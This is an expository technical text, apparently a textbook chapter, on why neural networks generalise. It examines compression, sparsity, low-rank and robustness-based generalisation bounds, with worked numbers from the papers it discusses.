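A network with a million weights may compute something that takes far fewer than a million numbers to write down. If so, it has little room to store the accidents of its training data. People call such a network sparse, but the word has at least four meanings:

- few of the weights differ from zero;
- few units respond strongly to any one class of input;
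- the weight matrices have low rank, so that each is a product of two much thinner matrices;
- the trained model depends on few of its training examples, and one could rebuild it from those.

Each of these can shorten a model's description, though a model may have one without the others.

### From bits to a bound

Suppose we fix a code before seeing any data. It gives each network a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin until the tosses spell out one of these strings, a particular string of $b$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-b}$. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the shares $q(f)$ in the earlier bound with unequal shares, where $\ln(1/q(f))$ becomes $b\ln 2$. We only need to rule out an expected error above the training error, which replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(1/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,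 every network $f$ with a description of $b$ bits then satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_P(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points only if the network's description is no longer than about 1,440 bits, enough for 45 weights of 32 bits each. One million such weights give a bound of 1,490 percentage points. The bound drops below 100 points only for descriptions shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

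Networks that memorise random labels can't get below this limit. There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, and each network produces only one of them. Fewer than $2^b$ networks have descriptions shorter than $b$ bits, so a network that perfectly fits a random labelling almost always needs about 166,000 bits to describe. The description-length bound therefore separates real labels from random ones if networks trained on real labels have much shorter descriptions.

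### Rebuilding a model from a few examples

A model that depends on few training examples can also be described briefly by listing those examples. A support vector machine, for instance, depends only on the examples nearest its boundary. The idea of using such a short list to bound error goes back to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1986.

Suppose a fixed procedure can rebuild the model from $k$ of the $m$ training examples, with $k$ chosen in advance. For any particular choice of $k$ examples, the rebuilt model owes nothing to the other $m-k$, which therefore act as a test set. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ choices, and allowing for all of them gives

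$$\mathrm{err}_P(f)-\mathrm{err}_{\text{rest}}(f)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom{m}{k}+\ln(1/\delta)}{2(m-k)}}$$

where $\mathrm{err}_{\text{rest}}$ is the error on the remaining examples. If 100 examples out of 50,000 are enough, the bound is 8.5 percentage points, and if it takes 1,000, the bound is 22 points.

Deep networks probably need far more examples. If the list had to include the 32% or so of ImageNet's training images to which Feldman and Zhang gave memorisation scores of at least 0.3, the bound would be at least 68 percentage points, however large the training set. The useful results for deep networks therefore come from describing the weights instead.

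### Why trained networks compress

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) traced compressibility to how noise fades inside a trained network. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. When they added random noise with a tenth of the signal's norm at one layer, the noise shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers.

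Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves 99 others unchanged. The signal lies along the strong direction, while noise of the same length spreads evenly over all 100. The matrix makes the signal ten times as long but the noise only about 1.4 times as long, so the noise falls from 100% of the signal's length to 14%. An adversary would put all the noise in the strong direction, where it would stay at 100%. A layer can therefore suppress random noise relative to the signal and still pass on a chosen disturbance in full, which fits the large difference that Szegedy and colleagues found between random and adversarial changes to images.

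The bound of Arora and colleagues improves on those based on spectral norms because it doesn't assume that every layer amplifies errors as much as it can. They fix a set of random matrices with entries of $\pm1$ in advance, and for each layer store only the inner product of its weights with each matrix. Rebuilding the layer from these numbers introduces an error that behaves like random noise, which the later layers suppress. If the compressed network has $q$ numbers with $r$ possible values each, its expected error is at most the share of the $m$ training examples that the original network classifies with a margin of at most $\gamma$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{q\ln r/m}$.

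Arora and colleagues give no percentage to compare with VGG-19's validation error of 7.55%, because they leave out constants, logarithms and factors of depth. They estimate how many numbers it takes to describe each of seven layers. One late layer has 2.36 million weights but needs only about 22,700 numbers. An early layer needs 3.46 million, nearly six times its number of weights. The seven estimates add up to 4.2 million, far more than the 50,000 training images, so the bound is still vacuous. The best of the earlier norm-based bounds, calculated with the same omissions, was around $10^{15}$.

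### Non-vacuous bounds from compression

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, 2018) instead applied existing compression methods and counted the bits needed to describe the result. They pruned (removed) most of the weights and restricted the rest to a small set of shared values. They also added noise to the remaining weights. Because the network tolerated this noise, its weights didn't need to be specified exactly, which saved nearly a quarter of the bits.

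For MNIST, Zhou and colleagues compressed LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, to 6.23 kilobytes and obtained an error bound of 46%. For ImageNet, they pruned two thirds of the weights of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and reached an effective size of 350 kilobytes. The error bound was 96.5%, while the pruned network got 40% of the validation images wrong. The square-root formula would have given about 123%, so this result needed a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem. They estimate that about 30 kilobytes would be enough for a sharp bound on a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy. The sharper form would give a bound of about 32% for that network, compared with a true error of 30%.

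Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shortened the descriptions further by changing how they trained the network. They wrote its weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a random matrix and $w$ is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only $w$. Since $\theta_0$ and $P$ are fixed beforehand, they cost nothing, and the description consists of $w$, rounded to a few shared values. Almost all the network's weights change during training and almost none of them are zero, so the network isn't sparse in the sense of having few non-zero weights. Its description is still much shorter than a pruned network's. On CIFAR-10, the method needed 1.2 kilobytes, while pruning needed 57.8 and gave a vacuous bound.

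| Data set | Bound of Zhou and colleagues | Bound of Lotfi and colleagues | Starting from a network trained on other images | Starting from a network trained on part of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.6% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

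The last column has the lowest figures, but they are the least useful for explaining generalisation. Lotfi and colleagues point out that nearly all the learning in this case happens before the description begins, and that testing the starting network on the remaining data gives an equally good bound. Similarly, the second-to-last column covers only what the network learned after its first training.

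The bounds in the middle column cover all of the learning, but they apply to networks that are much less accurate than those people use. The ImageNet network takes up 46.3 kilobytes, and working backwards from its size and bound suggests that it gets nearly three quarters of its *training* images wrong. The network that Zhou and colleagues compressed got 35% wrong. So the bound for ImageNet fell by three points because the description was short enough to more than make up for much worse predictions. The same calculation suggests that the CIFAR-10 network gets about a third of its training images wrong, whereas ordinary networks fit them all and have test errors as low as 3.5%.

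### Short prompts for language models

Large language models have billions of weights, but the instructions that people give them are short. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error of a prompt for detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A language model is used to encode the prompt, with fewer bits for prompts to which it assigns higher probability. Telling this model beforehand that the prompt would be about hate speech further reduced the number of bits needed for likely prompts.

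An automated search that minimised the bound found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to encode. With 160 labelled examples, its bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone found a prompt of about 120 bits that listed characteristics such as race and religion. This longer prompt had a lower training error (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1%), and its bound was 95.3% when adjusted to the same number of examples.

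This is a small experiment on one task, but its results match the theory's predictions. The theory explains why choosing a prompt using little data needn't lead to overfitting. The bound treats the language model as fixed in advance, so it doesn't explain why the model itself generalises.

### Low-rank matrices

A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers, but if its rank is 10, two matrices with 10,000 numbers each are enough to describe it. Ordinary training may favour such matrices. For a network without ReLUs, all the layers multiply together into one matrix $A$. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, build on an earlier theorem that the smallest sum of squared weights over $L$ layers that can produce $A$ is

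$$L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which $A$ stretches its main directions. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Compare a matrix with a single singular value of 16 to one with four of 4. With one layer, the sums are 256 and 64, so weight decay favours the matrix with four. With four layers, they are 16 and 32, and weight decay favours the matrix of rank one. A similar effect occurs in networks with ReLUs under certain conditions.

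Ledent and colleagues prove that, for networks of width $W$, depth $L$ and rank $r$, the number of examples needed grows as $WrL^2$, ignoring logarithms and norm-dependent factors that matter less the closer the weight matrices are to exactly low rank. A bound that counts every weight grows as $W^2L^2$. For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, the requirement falls from about 100 million examples to about one million. This is a rate of growth with unspecified constants, so it can't be compared with a measured test error. A million examples is also still twenty times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

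### Few active units

The evidence about active units is purely experimental. In *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) switched off the units in a late layer one by one, starting with those that responded most strongly to a given class, until accuracy on that class fell to chance. They then repeated this starting with the units that responded most weakly. Networks trained on real labels relied on a small group of units for each class, and the group grew as the share of random labels increased.

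One study combined two measures of sparseness into an estimate of the generalisation gap for 80 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The estimate correlated with the true gap at 0.979 on the 72 networks used to fit the formula, and it also worked well on the other eight. But the networks differed in how many of their labels were random, and the number of random labels affects both the gap and the number of units a network needs. The correlation would therefore be high even if unit sparseness had no effect on generalisation.

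### What compressibility explains

A short description is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary, as with capacity and stability. Lotfi and colleagues don't claim that networks which generalise must be compressible. Zhou and colleagues prove that overfitting limits compression. If a classifier does better on its training examples than on new ones, someone who has it can partly tell which examples it trained on, so it must carry information about them. But this theorem is equivalent to the claim that a short description is sufficient, since it means that a network with a short enough description can't overfit much.

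The number of zero weights is a poor guide to generalisation. Unpruned networks generalise well, and a network that memorises can often lose many of its weights and still fit its training data. Zhou and colleagues trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. They could remove half the weights from each network with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they pruned more heavily, the networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy faster.

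More pruning also doesn't always improve the guarantee. Removing weights shortens the description but eventually raises the training error, so the best bound comes from an intermediate amount of pruning, which Lotfi and colleagues search for by varying the length of $w$. Pruning may improve the network's actual predictions if it removes what the network stored about wrong labels, but Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that it will worsen them if it removes what the network stored about rare but genuine examples.

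A more serious problem is that most of these bounds apply to the compressed network, not the original. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result. The compressed network only has to match the original on the training images, so the two could differ on other images. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the framework so that the bounds of Arora and colleagues also hold for the original network, but this doesn't make vacuous bounds useful. The non-vacuous bounds on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 still apply only to the compressed network.

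Zhou and colleagues left open why trained networks can be pruned. Lotfi and colleagues say that trained networks are compressible because the data have structure, and a network that fits the data reflects that structure. They tested this by destroying the structure in stages, using a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron with 500,000 weights each. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so it relies on neighbouring pixels being related.

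On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network was more compressible than the perceptron and had the better bound. Shuffling the pixels made the convolutional network much less compressible and its bound worse than the perceptron's. The perceptron's bound did not worsen because that network had never used the arrangement of the pixels. With shuffled labels, both networks had bounds of 100% at every length of $w$.

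This is better evidence than a correlation across trained networks, because Lotfi and colleagues changed the data and compressibility changed with it. The result also shows that compressibility depends on how well the network's design suits the data. They found little sign that compressibility depends on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Training on all the images at every step gave bounds of 11.2% on MNIST and 75.3% on CIFAR-10 with a standard 18-layer network, compared with 11.55% and 74.68% for stochastic training.

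Compressibility is a persuasive but incomplete explanation of why networks generalise, since it depends on the structure of photographs. The bounds also wrongly favour networks with fewer weights, when larger networks usually generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that better compression methods might make the bounds favour larger networks instead.

A short description also does not protect a model against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression that distinguishes 3s from 7s has just one weight per pixel and is still easy to fool.

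### Sparse algorithms cannot be uniformly stable

Sparseness and stability both lead to small generalisation gaps, but *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that the lasso cannot have both. The lasso is a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which makes many of the weights exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights instead and usually leaves all of them non-zero.

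Their proof gives the algorithm two copies of every feature. The lasso's penalty is the same whether one copy has all the weight or the two share it, so many solutions tie, and a single example can decide between them. Suppose that 1,000 training examples have the features $(1,1)$ and the label 1, and one more has the features $(0,1)$ and the label 0. Each algorithm minimises the sum of squared errors plus 100 times its penalty:

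| | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with the extra example | (0.95, 0) | (0.478, 0.474) |
| Weights without it | any split of 0.95, such as (0, 0.95) | (0.476, 0.476) |
| Prediction for the extra example, after training with it | 0 | 0.474 |
| Prediction for the extra example, after training without it | up to 0.95 | 0.476 |

With the lasso, removing one example out of 1,001 can change a prediction from 0 to 0.95, and adding more examples of the first kind doesn't reduce the change. The same removal changes the ridge prediction by about 0.002. Xu and colleagues show that the lasso's stability constant is at least the largest loss it could have on any example labelled zero when trained on half as many features. This lower bound doesn't shrink as the number of training examples $m$ grows, whereas ridge regression's constant falls as $1/m$.

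No rule for breaking ties solves the lasso's problem. If the rule always put the weight on the first copy, an extra example with the features $(1,0)$ would cause the same jump. Sharing the weight equally would halve the jump but give up sparseness. Exact copies are rare in practice, but highly correlated features are common, and the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest. Which one it keeps varies from sample to sample.

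In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (2012), the same three researchers extended the result from the lasso to sparse algorithms in general, and concluded that there is a trade-off between sparsity and stability. "Sparse" here means that an algorithm uses few features. An algorithm that always returns zero weights is both sparse and stable, but only because it always makes the same prediction.

The two properties therefore can't both be necessary for generalisation, because then no useful algorithm could generalise. Ridge regression can generalise without being sparse, and the lasso can do so without being uniformly stable. A simpler example is the classifier described earlier that counts the positive labels in its training set. It is as unstable as an algorithm can be, but it returns one of only two constant functions, so one bit is enough to describe its output. With 50,000 examples, its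 generalisation gap is at most 0.6 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Sparseness conflicts with uniform stability, which must hold even for the worst possible data set. On-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap, so a sparse algorithm with a small expected gap is stable on average.

The lasso is nevertheless robust to adversarial changes in its training inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that it gives the best solution when an adversary can change each feature's column of training values by a vector of length at most $c$. The worst change aligns every column's disturbance with the existing errors, so feature $i$ adds $c|w_i|$ to the length of the error vector, and these additions sum to the lasso penalty. An algorithm can therefore be robust to such changes and still depend heavily on whether one training example is present.

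## Robustness: how much the loss changes near a training example

Although the lasso is unstable, it has a generalisation bound that doesn't rely on stability, because its penalty limits how fast its predictions can change from one input to the next. With all its weights at zero, the lasso would have no penalty and an average squared error of $Y$, the mean squared label. It chooses the weights that minimise the sum of error and penalty, so that sum is at most $Y$. If the penalty is $c\sum_i|w_i|$, then $\sum_i|w_i|\le Y/c$. Changing every feature by up to $\gamma$ therefore changes the prediction by at most $\gamma Y/c$, so a new example close to a training example has nearly the same loss.

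*Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) builds a general theory on this kind of argument. The theory formalises the intuition that a network does well on new images because they resemble the ones it was trained on. Adversarial examples seem to contradict that intuition.

### From cells to a bound

Divide the space of all possible examples, each an input with its label, into $K$ cells before seeing any data. Xu and Mannor call an algorithm $A$ $(K,\epsilon)$-robust if, for every training example $s$ and every possible example $z$ in the same cell,

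$$\big|\mathcal{L}(A(S);s)-\mathcal{L}(A(S);z)\big|\;\le\;\epsilon(S)$$

The value of $\epsilon$ may depend on the training set $S$, but the cells cannot. The condition places no limit on the loss in cells that contain no training examples.

To get from here to the generalisation gap, let $m_k$ be the number of the $m$ training examples in cell $k$, $p_k$ the probability that a new example falls in it, and $a_k$ the average loss of new examples there. The expected error is $\sum_k p_ka_k$, so the gap splits into two parts:

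$$\text{gap}\;=\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\Big(p_k-\frac{m_k}{m}\Big)\;+\;\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m}\,a_k-\mathrm{err}_S(A(S))\Big]$$

The part in square brackets compares each training example's loss with the average loss in its cell. Every loss in the cell is within $\epsilon$ of the training example's loss, so their average is too, and this part is at most $\epsilon$.

For losses between 0 and 1, the first part is at most $\sum_k|p_k-m_k/m|$, the total mismatch between how often training examples fall in each cell and how often new ones will. This total is twice the largest mismatch for any group of cells taken together. There are $2^K$ such groups, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given group's frequency exceeds its probability by $\lambda/2$ to $e^{-m\lambda^2/2}$. Adding up these chances, setting the sum to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the theorem. With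 probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\mathrm{err}_P(A(S))-\mathrm{err}_S(A(S))\big|\;\le\;\epsilon(S)+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Unlike a capacity bound, which counts functions, the proof counts groups of cells, so the network can be any size and the algorithm can choose it in any way, as long as the loss stays nearly constant around the training examples. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, 100 cells add 5.4 percentage points to $\epsilon$, and 1,000 cells add 16.7.

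The argument uses the data only through how often examples fall in each cell, so it also works for some data that aren't independent. Xu and Mannor prove a weaker bound for examples from a Markov chain, in which each example may depend on the one before, as with successive observations of a moving robot.

### Classifiers with a wide margin

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the same prediction to every input within a distance $\gamma$ of a training input, so that no adversarial change shorter than $\gamma$ exists for any training input. We can divide the inputs into regions less than $\gamma$ across and split each region into two cells, one per label. Every example in a cell that contains a training example has the same label and prediction as that training example, so it has the same loss, and $\epsilon=0$.

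In the mango example, each mango is a point in a square of side 1. If the margin is 0.1, a grid of 15 by 15 small squares is fine enough, and counting each square once for each of the two labels gives 450 cells. With 10,000 mangoes, the gap is at most 25 percentage points. The capacity bound for straight lines was better, at under 12 points, but this one holds for a boundary of any shape that stays 0.1 away from every training mango. The margin is known only after training. Making the bound hold for all $K$ at once allows for this and raises the bound by only about half a point.

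Adding a third measurement, such as weight, turns the square into a cube. The grid then needs 18 divisions along each side and 11,664 cells altogether, and the bound rises to 127 points.

The guarantee can still hold if a few training examples are close to the boundary. Xu and Mannor define pseudo-robustness, which requires the condition to hold for only some of the training examples, and they add the share of exceptions to the bound. If 2% of the mangoes lay within 0.1 of the boundary, the bound would rise from 25 points to 27. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses the same approach for inputs outside a bounded region, because a finite number of small cells can't cover an unbounded space.

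### A weaker condition that is equivalent to generalisation

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation as the training set grows, and conclude that robustness is fundamental to successful learning. This result seems hard to reconcile with the view that fragile networks generalise.

The weaker form compares whole test sets with the training set. For each size $m$, choose a collection $D_m$ of possible test sets of $m$ examples such that the chance of drawing a test set in $D_m$ approaches 1 as $m$ grows. The algorithm is weakly robust if one can choose these collections so that

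$$\limsup_{m\to\infty}\;\max_{T\in D_m}\big[\mathrm{err}_T(A(S))-\mathrm{err}_S(A(S))\big]\;\le\;0$$

where $\mathrm{err}_T$ is the average loss on the test set $T$. If this holds, almost every fresh test set has an average loss close to the training error or below it, and the rare exceptions can't raise the expected error much because the loss is bounded. Conversely, if the algorithm generalises, let $D_m$ contain every test set whose average loss is at most slightly above the training error. Averages over many independent examples settle near their expected value, so almost all test sets qualify.

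The equivalence is correct, but it holds because weak robustness is almost the definition of generalisation. The condition does not involve the distance between inputs. A network can have an adversarial example next to every image and still be weakly robust, because a test set of adversarial images has almost no chance of being drawn and $D_m$ can exclude it.

The collections may also depend on the training set, which makes the condition much weaker than uniform convergence. For example, Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier is weakly robust because $D_m$ can leave out the one noise-reversed copy of the training set on which the classifier fails. Uniform convergence can't exclude all such copies at once.

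Weak robustness, like on-average stability, therefore restates generalisation without explaining it. An explanation based on robustness must use the original definition, with its cells and $\epsilon$.

### Cells too large or too many

For image classifiers, that definition leads to a dilemma over the size of the cells.

If the cells are large, they contain adversarial examples. When the loss is always 0 or 1, a single misclassified point in the same cell as a correctly classified training image makes $\epsilon=1$, and the bound is vacuous regardless of the number of cells. A loss based on the network's confidence would hardly help, since networks often misclassify adversarial images with high confidence. Pseudo-robustness doesn't help either, because it allows only a few training images to be exceptions, and nearly every image has adversarial examples close to it.

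If the cells are small, there are too many of them. With 50,000 training examples, the bound reaches 100 percentage points at about 36,000 cells. That many cells can separate light from dark in just 15 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, leaving the others free to take any value. Dividing every pixel's 0-to-1 range into steps of 0.1 gives $10^{784}$ cells. Even these may be too large, because the changes that reduced the digit network's accuracy to zero averaged 0.065 per pixel.

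Xu and Mannor show that neural networks are robust in their sense. If the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most $\alpha$, and no unit's output changes faster than $\beta$ times its input, then moving every pixel by up to $\gamma$ changes the output of a network with $d$ layers by at most $(\alpha\beta)^d\gamma$. This limit doesn't depend on the number of units per layer, which is promising for large networks, but it is multiplied by $\alpha\beta$ at every layer and can become very large in deep ones. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, cite an estimate of around $10^{40}$ for a limit of this kind on how fast the output of VGG-19 can change. Guaranteeing that the output changes by no more than 0.1 would then require cells about $10^{-41}$ wide.

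The cells don't have to form a grid. A classifier that divides the inputs into fixed regions and gives each region the majority label of its training examples has $\epsilon=0$, because its own regions, split by label, can serve as the cells. A trained network would also have $\epsilon=0$, with very few cells, if the cells followed its decision boundaries. The theorem doesn't apply to such cells, because those boundaries depend on the training set. Xu and Mannor left open whether a useful bound exists for cells that adapt to the data.

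### Counting only the occupied cells

Most of the $10^{784}$ cells contain patterns that no one would recognise as a digit, so it seems wasteful to count them. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, found a way to avoid it. If the training examples occupy $k_S$ of the $K$ cells, and the learned function's loss is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

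$$\mathrm{err}_P\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S+\epsilon(S)+(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{k_S\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{2k_S\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}$$

The total number of cells now appears only inside a logarithm. This is hard to prove because new examples can fall in cells with no training examples, where the loss could be anything. Kawaguchi and colleagues bound the total probability of these empty cells instead of handling them one by one. The occupied cells contain all the training examples, so their frequencies add up to 1. If their probabilities are close to their frequencies, the probabilities also add up to nearly 1, leaving little for all the empty cells together.

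Earlier work had shown that the dependence on $\sqrt K$ is unavoidable for the worst distribution. The new bound depends on the data, so it can be tighter when the distribution is more favourable. For instance, if the cells' probabilities, ranked from highest to lowest, fall exponentially, the number of occupied cells grows only about as fast as a power of $\ln m$, however many cells there are.

Kawaguchi and colleagues counted cells for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four other image collections, and describe the improvement as exponential. They compared only $K$ with $k_S$, however, and calculated neither $\epsilon$ nor the full bound. The constants and the logarithm make a large difference. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two bounds add the following to $\epsilon$:

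| Cells | Occupied cells | Original bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 16.7 points | 20.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 527 points | 26.8 points |
| $10^{784}$ | 30 | over $10^{391}$ points | 469 points |
| $10^{784}$ | 50,000 | over $10^{391}$ points | about 372,000 points |

The second row shows a real gain. In the third row, the logarithm is still too large. With $10^{784}$ cells, $\ln(2K/\delta)$ is about 1,809, which makes the improved bound vacuous if the images occupy three or more cells.

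The last row is the realistic one for the grid with sides of 0.1, where two images share a cell only if all 784 pixels fall in matching intervals. Apart from near-duplicates, almost every image probably has a cell to itself. The number of occupied cells is then tiny compared with $K$, as Kawaguchi and colleagues report, but this would be true of any 50,000 images, since they can't occupy more than 50,000 cells. A new image will also almost certainly land in an empty cell, where the robustness condition doesn't limit its loss, so a network could be perfectly robust within every occupied cell and still get every new image wrong.

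They also tried two coarser partitions. In one, they kept the labels of 5,000 training images and treated the rest as unlabelled. Each unlabelled image had a cell containing the inputs closer to it than to any other unlabelled image. For MNIST this makes 55,000 cells, and the improved bound is non-vacuous only if the 5,000 labelled images occupy at most 36 of them.

In the other, they reduced each image to three numbers and divided the range of each number into ten parts, which makes 1,000 cells. The training images occupied fewer than 30. At these sizes, the improved bound is tighter than the original only if the images occupy 20 cells or fewer. (The paper also gives the total number of cells as 100, which would favour the original bound even more.)

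More importantly, each of the three numbers is an average of all the pixels with random positive weights, so it is close to the image's overall brightness. A cell therefore contains images of similar brightness, whatever they show. This keeps one term of the bound small, because few cells are occupied, but it makes the other term, $\epsilon$, almost inevitably 1, because a network only has to misclassify one possible image of a given brightness.

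### The best possible classifier

Than and colleagues argue that $\epsilon$ is the deeper problem, because it can make the bound vacuous even for the best possible classifier. Suppose two classes overlap, so that in some region examples of both occur arbitrarily close together. The Bayes classifier gives each input its more probable label and has the lowest possible error. They prove that if the overlapping region is divided into any finite number of cells, the loss of the Bayes classifier changes by 1 within at least one of them. Such a cell contains two almost identical inputs with different labels, and if the classifier gives both the same label, it is right about one and wrong about the other.

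Once a training example falls in that cell, $\epsilon=1$ and the bound exceeds 100%, even if the overlap is so rare that the classifier's true error is close to zero. Collecting more data doesn't bring the bound back below 100%.

The theorem has limited scope because its proof needs cells that contain both labels, and Xu and Mannor split their cells by label in several of their examples. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the label is positive with probability 80% above 0.5 and 20% below it. The Bayes classifier predicts positive above 0.5 and is wrong 20% of the time. Make four cells by dividing the inputs at 0.5 and splitting each half by label. The classifier is always right in two of the cells and always wrong in the other two, so the loss is constant within each cell and $\epsilon=0$. With 50,000 examples, the original bound is 21.5%, only 1.5 percentage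 points above the true error rate.

This depends on placing a cell border exactly on the decision boundary. With 99 equal intervals, the boundary runs through the middle one, and a training example there brings $\epsilon$ back to 1. Pseudo-robustness still gives a bound of about 29% in this case, because only about 1% of the examples are in the middle interval. So the objection is decisive against the plain definition with ordinary cells, but overlapping classes alone don't make every bound of this type vacuous.

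Than and colleagues calculated Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound for 20 networks trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 15.9% and 30.2%. They used 10,000 cells, each containing the images closest to one randomly chosen photograph. Every bound was vacuous because it exceeded 100%, and the values ranged from 133.7% to 152.7%. The training error and $\epsilon$ alone added up to more than 100% for every network. Under this loss $\epsilon$ can only be 0 or 1, so it must have been 1 each time. If it had been 0, the bounds would have been between 33.7% and 52.7%, so the number of cells was no longer the main obstacle with over a million training images.

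Than and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ from ordinary validation photographs, without attacking the networks. The estimate is 1 if any cell contains both a correctly classified photograph and a misclassified one. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that robustness-based bounds can't readily be computed exactly from a training set. That doesn't matter here, because an estimate from photographs can only be too low, and this one is already at its maximum.

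The problem arises when the proof introduces $\epsilon$. The exact expression for the gap contains only $a_k$, the average loss of new examples in each cell, but the proof replaces the difference between this average and a training example's loss with the largest possible difference. Suppose a network classifies every training image in a cell correctly but would misclassify one in a million of the new images that fall there. The average loss in the cell is 0.000001, while $\epsilon$ is 1. Adversarial images that never occur in ordinary data add nothing to the average. The bound's condition is therefore much stronger than generalisation requires, and a network can fail it around every training image without making any additional errors on new ones.

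Than and colleagues suggest that a model can generalise well if it lacks adversarial robustness in only a few small areas. Image classifiers have many such areas, because there is one next to almost every image. The explanation could still apply to them if ordinary images rarely fall into these areas, which is the sense of "small" that matters for the generalisation gap.

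## Average sensitivity: over trained networks and over inputs

Xu and Mannor's bound is vacuous for image classifiers because it uses the largest change in loss anywhere in a cell, and adversarial examples keep that change large. An average could be small even when the maximum is large. Zahavy and colleagues average over the networks that training could have produced, while other researchers keep a single network and average over inputs.

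### A distribution of networks

Training a deep network involves chance because the initial weights are random, stochastic gradient descent visits the examples in random order, and dropout switches off random units. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different networks, and we can treat the algorithm as producing a distribution over networks. Zahavy and colleagues argue that only this distribution needs to be robust, so the algorithm can still generalise well if some of the networks are sensitive to adversarial changes, as long as most are not.

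The definition appears in Feng, Zahavy and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness of Deep Learning Algorithms*, which is the first version of the same paper. Divide the space of examples into $K$ fixed cells, as before, and let $C(s)$ be the cell that contains the training example $s$. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(K,\bar\epsilon)$-ensemble robust if, for every training set $S$ and every example $s$ in it,

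$$\mathbb{E}_A\Big[\max_{z\in C(s)}\big|\mathcal{L}(A(S);s)-\mathcal{L}(A(S);z)\big|\Big]\;\le\;\bar\epsilon$$

The average is over the algorithm's random choices. When the loss is 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 for a network that classifies $s$ correctly but misclassifies another point in the cell of $s$. If 3% of the trained networks have such an error near a given training image and the rest have none, the average for that image is 0.03. Xu and Mannor's $\epsilon$ would be 1, because it must hold for every network the algorithm might return.

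Their proof carries over almost unchanged. The mismatch between the cells' frequencies and their probabilities does not involve the network at all, and the largest change in loss is at most $\bar\epsilon$ on average over networks. For losses between 0 and 1, a lemma by Feng and colleagues therefore states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

$$\mathbb{E}_A\,|\text{gap}|\;\le\;\bar\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

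### From the average network to the one at hand

The lemma limits the average gap over many runs, but people usually train one network and want a guarantee for that one. Feng and colleagues give two theorems for this case. Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the choice of network,

$$|\text{gap}|\;\le\;\bar\epsilon+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2\delta}}+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

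where $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the variance, from one network to another, of the largest change in loss near a training example. The lesson they draw is that an algorithm should be consistent as well as robust on average.

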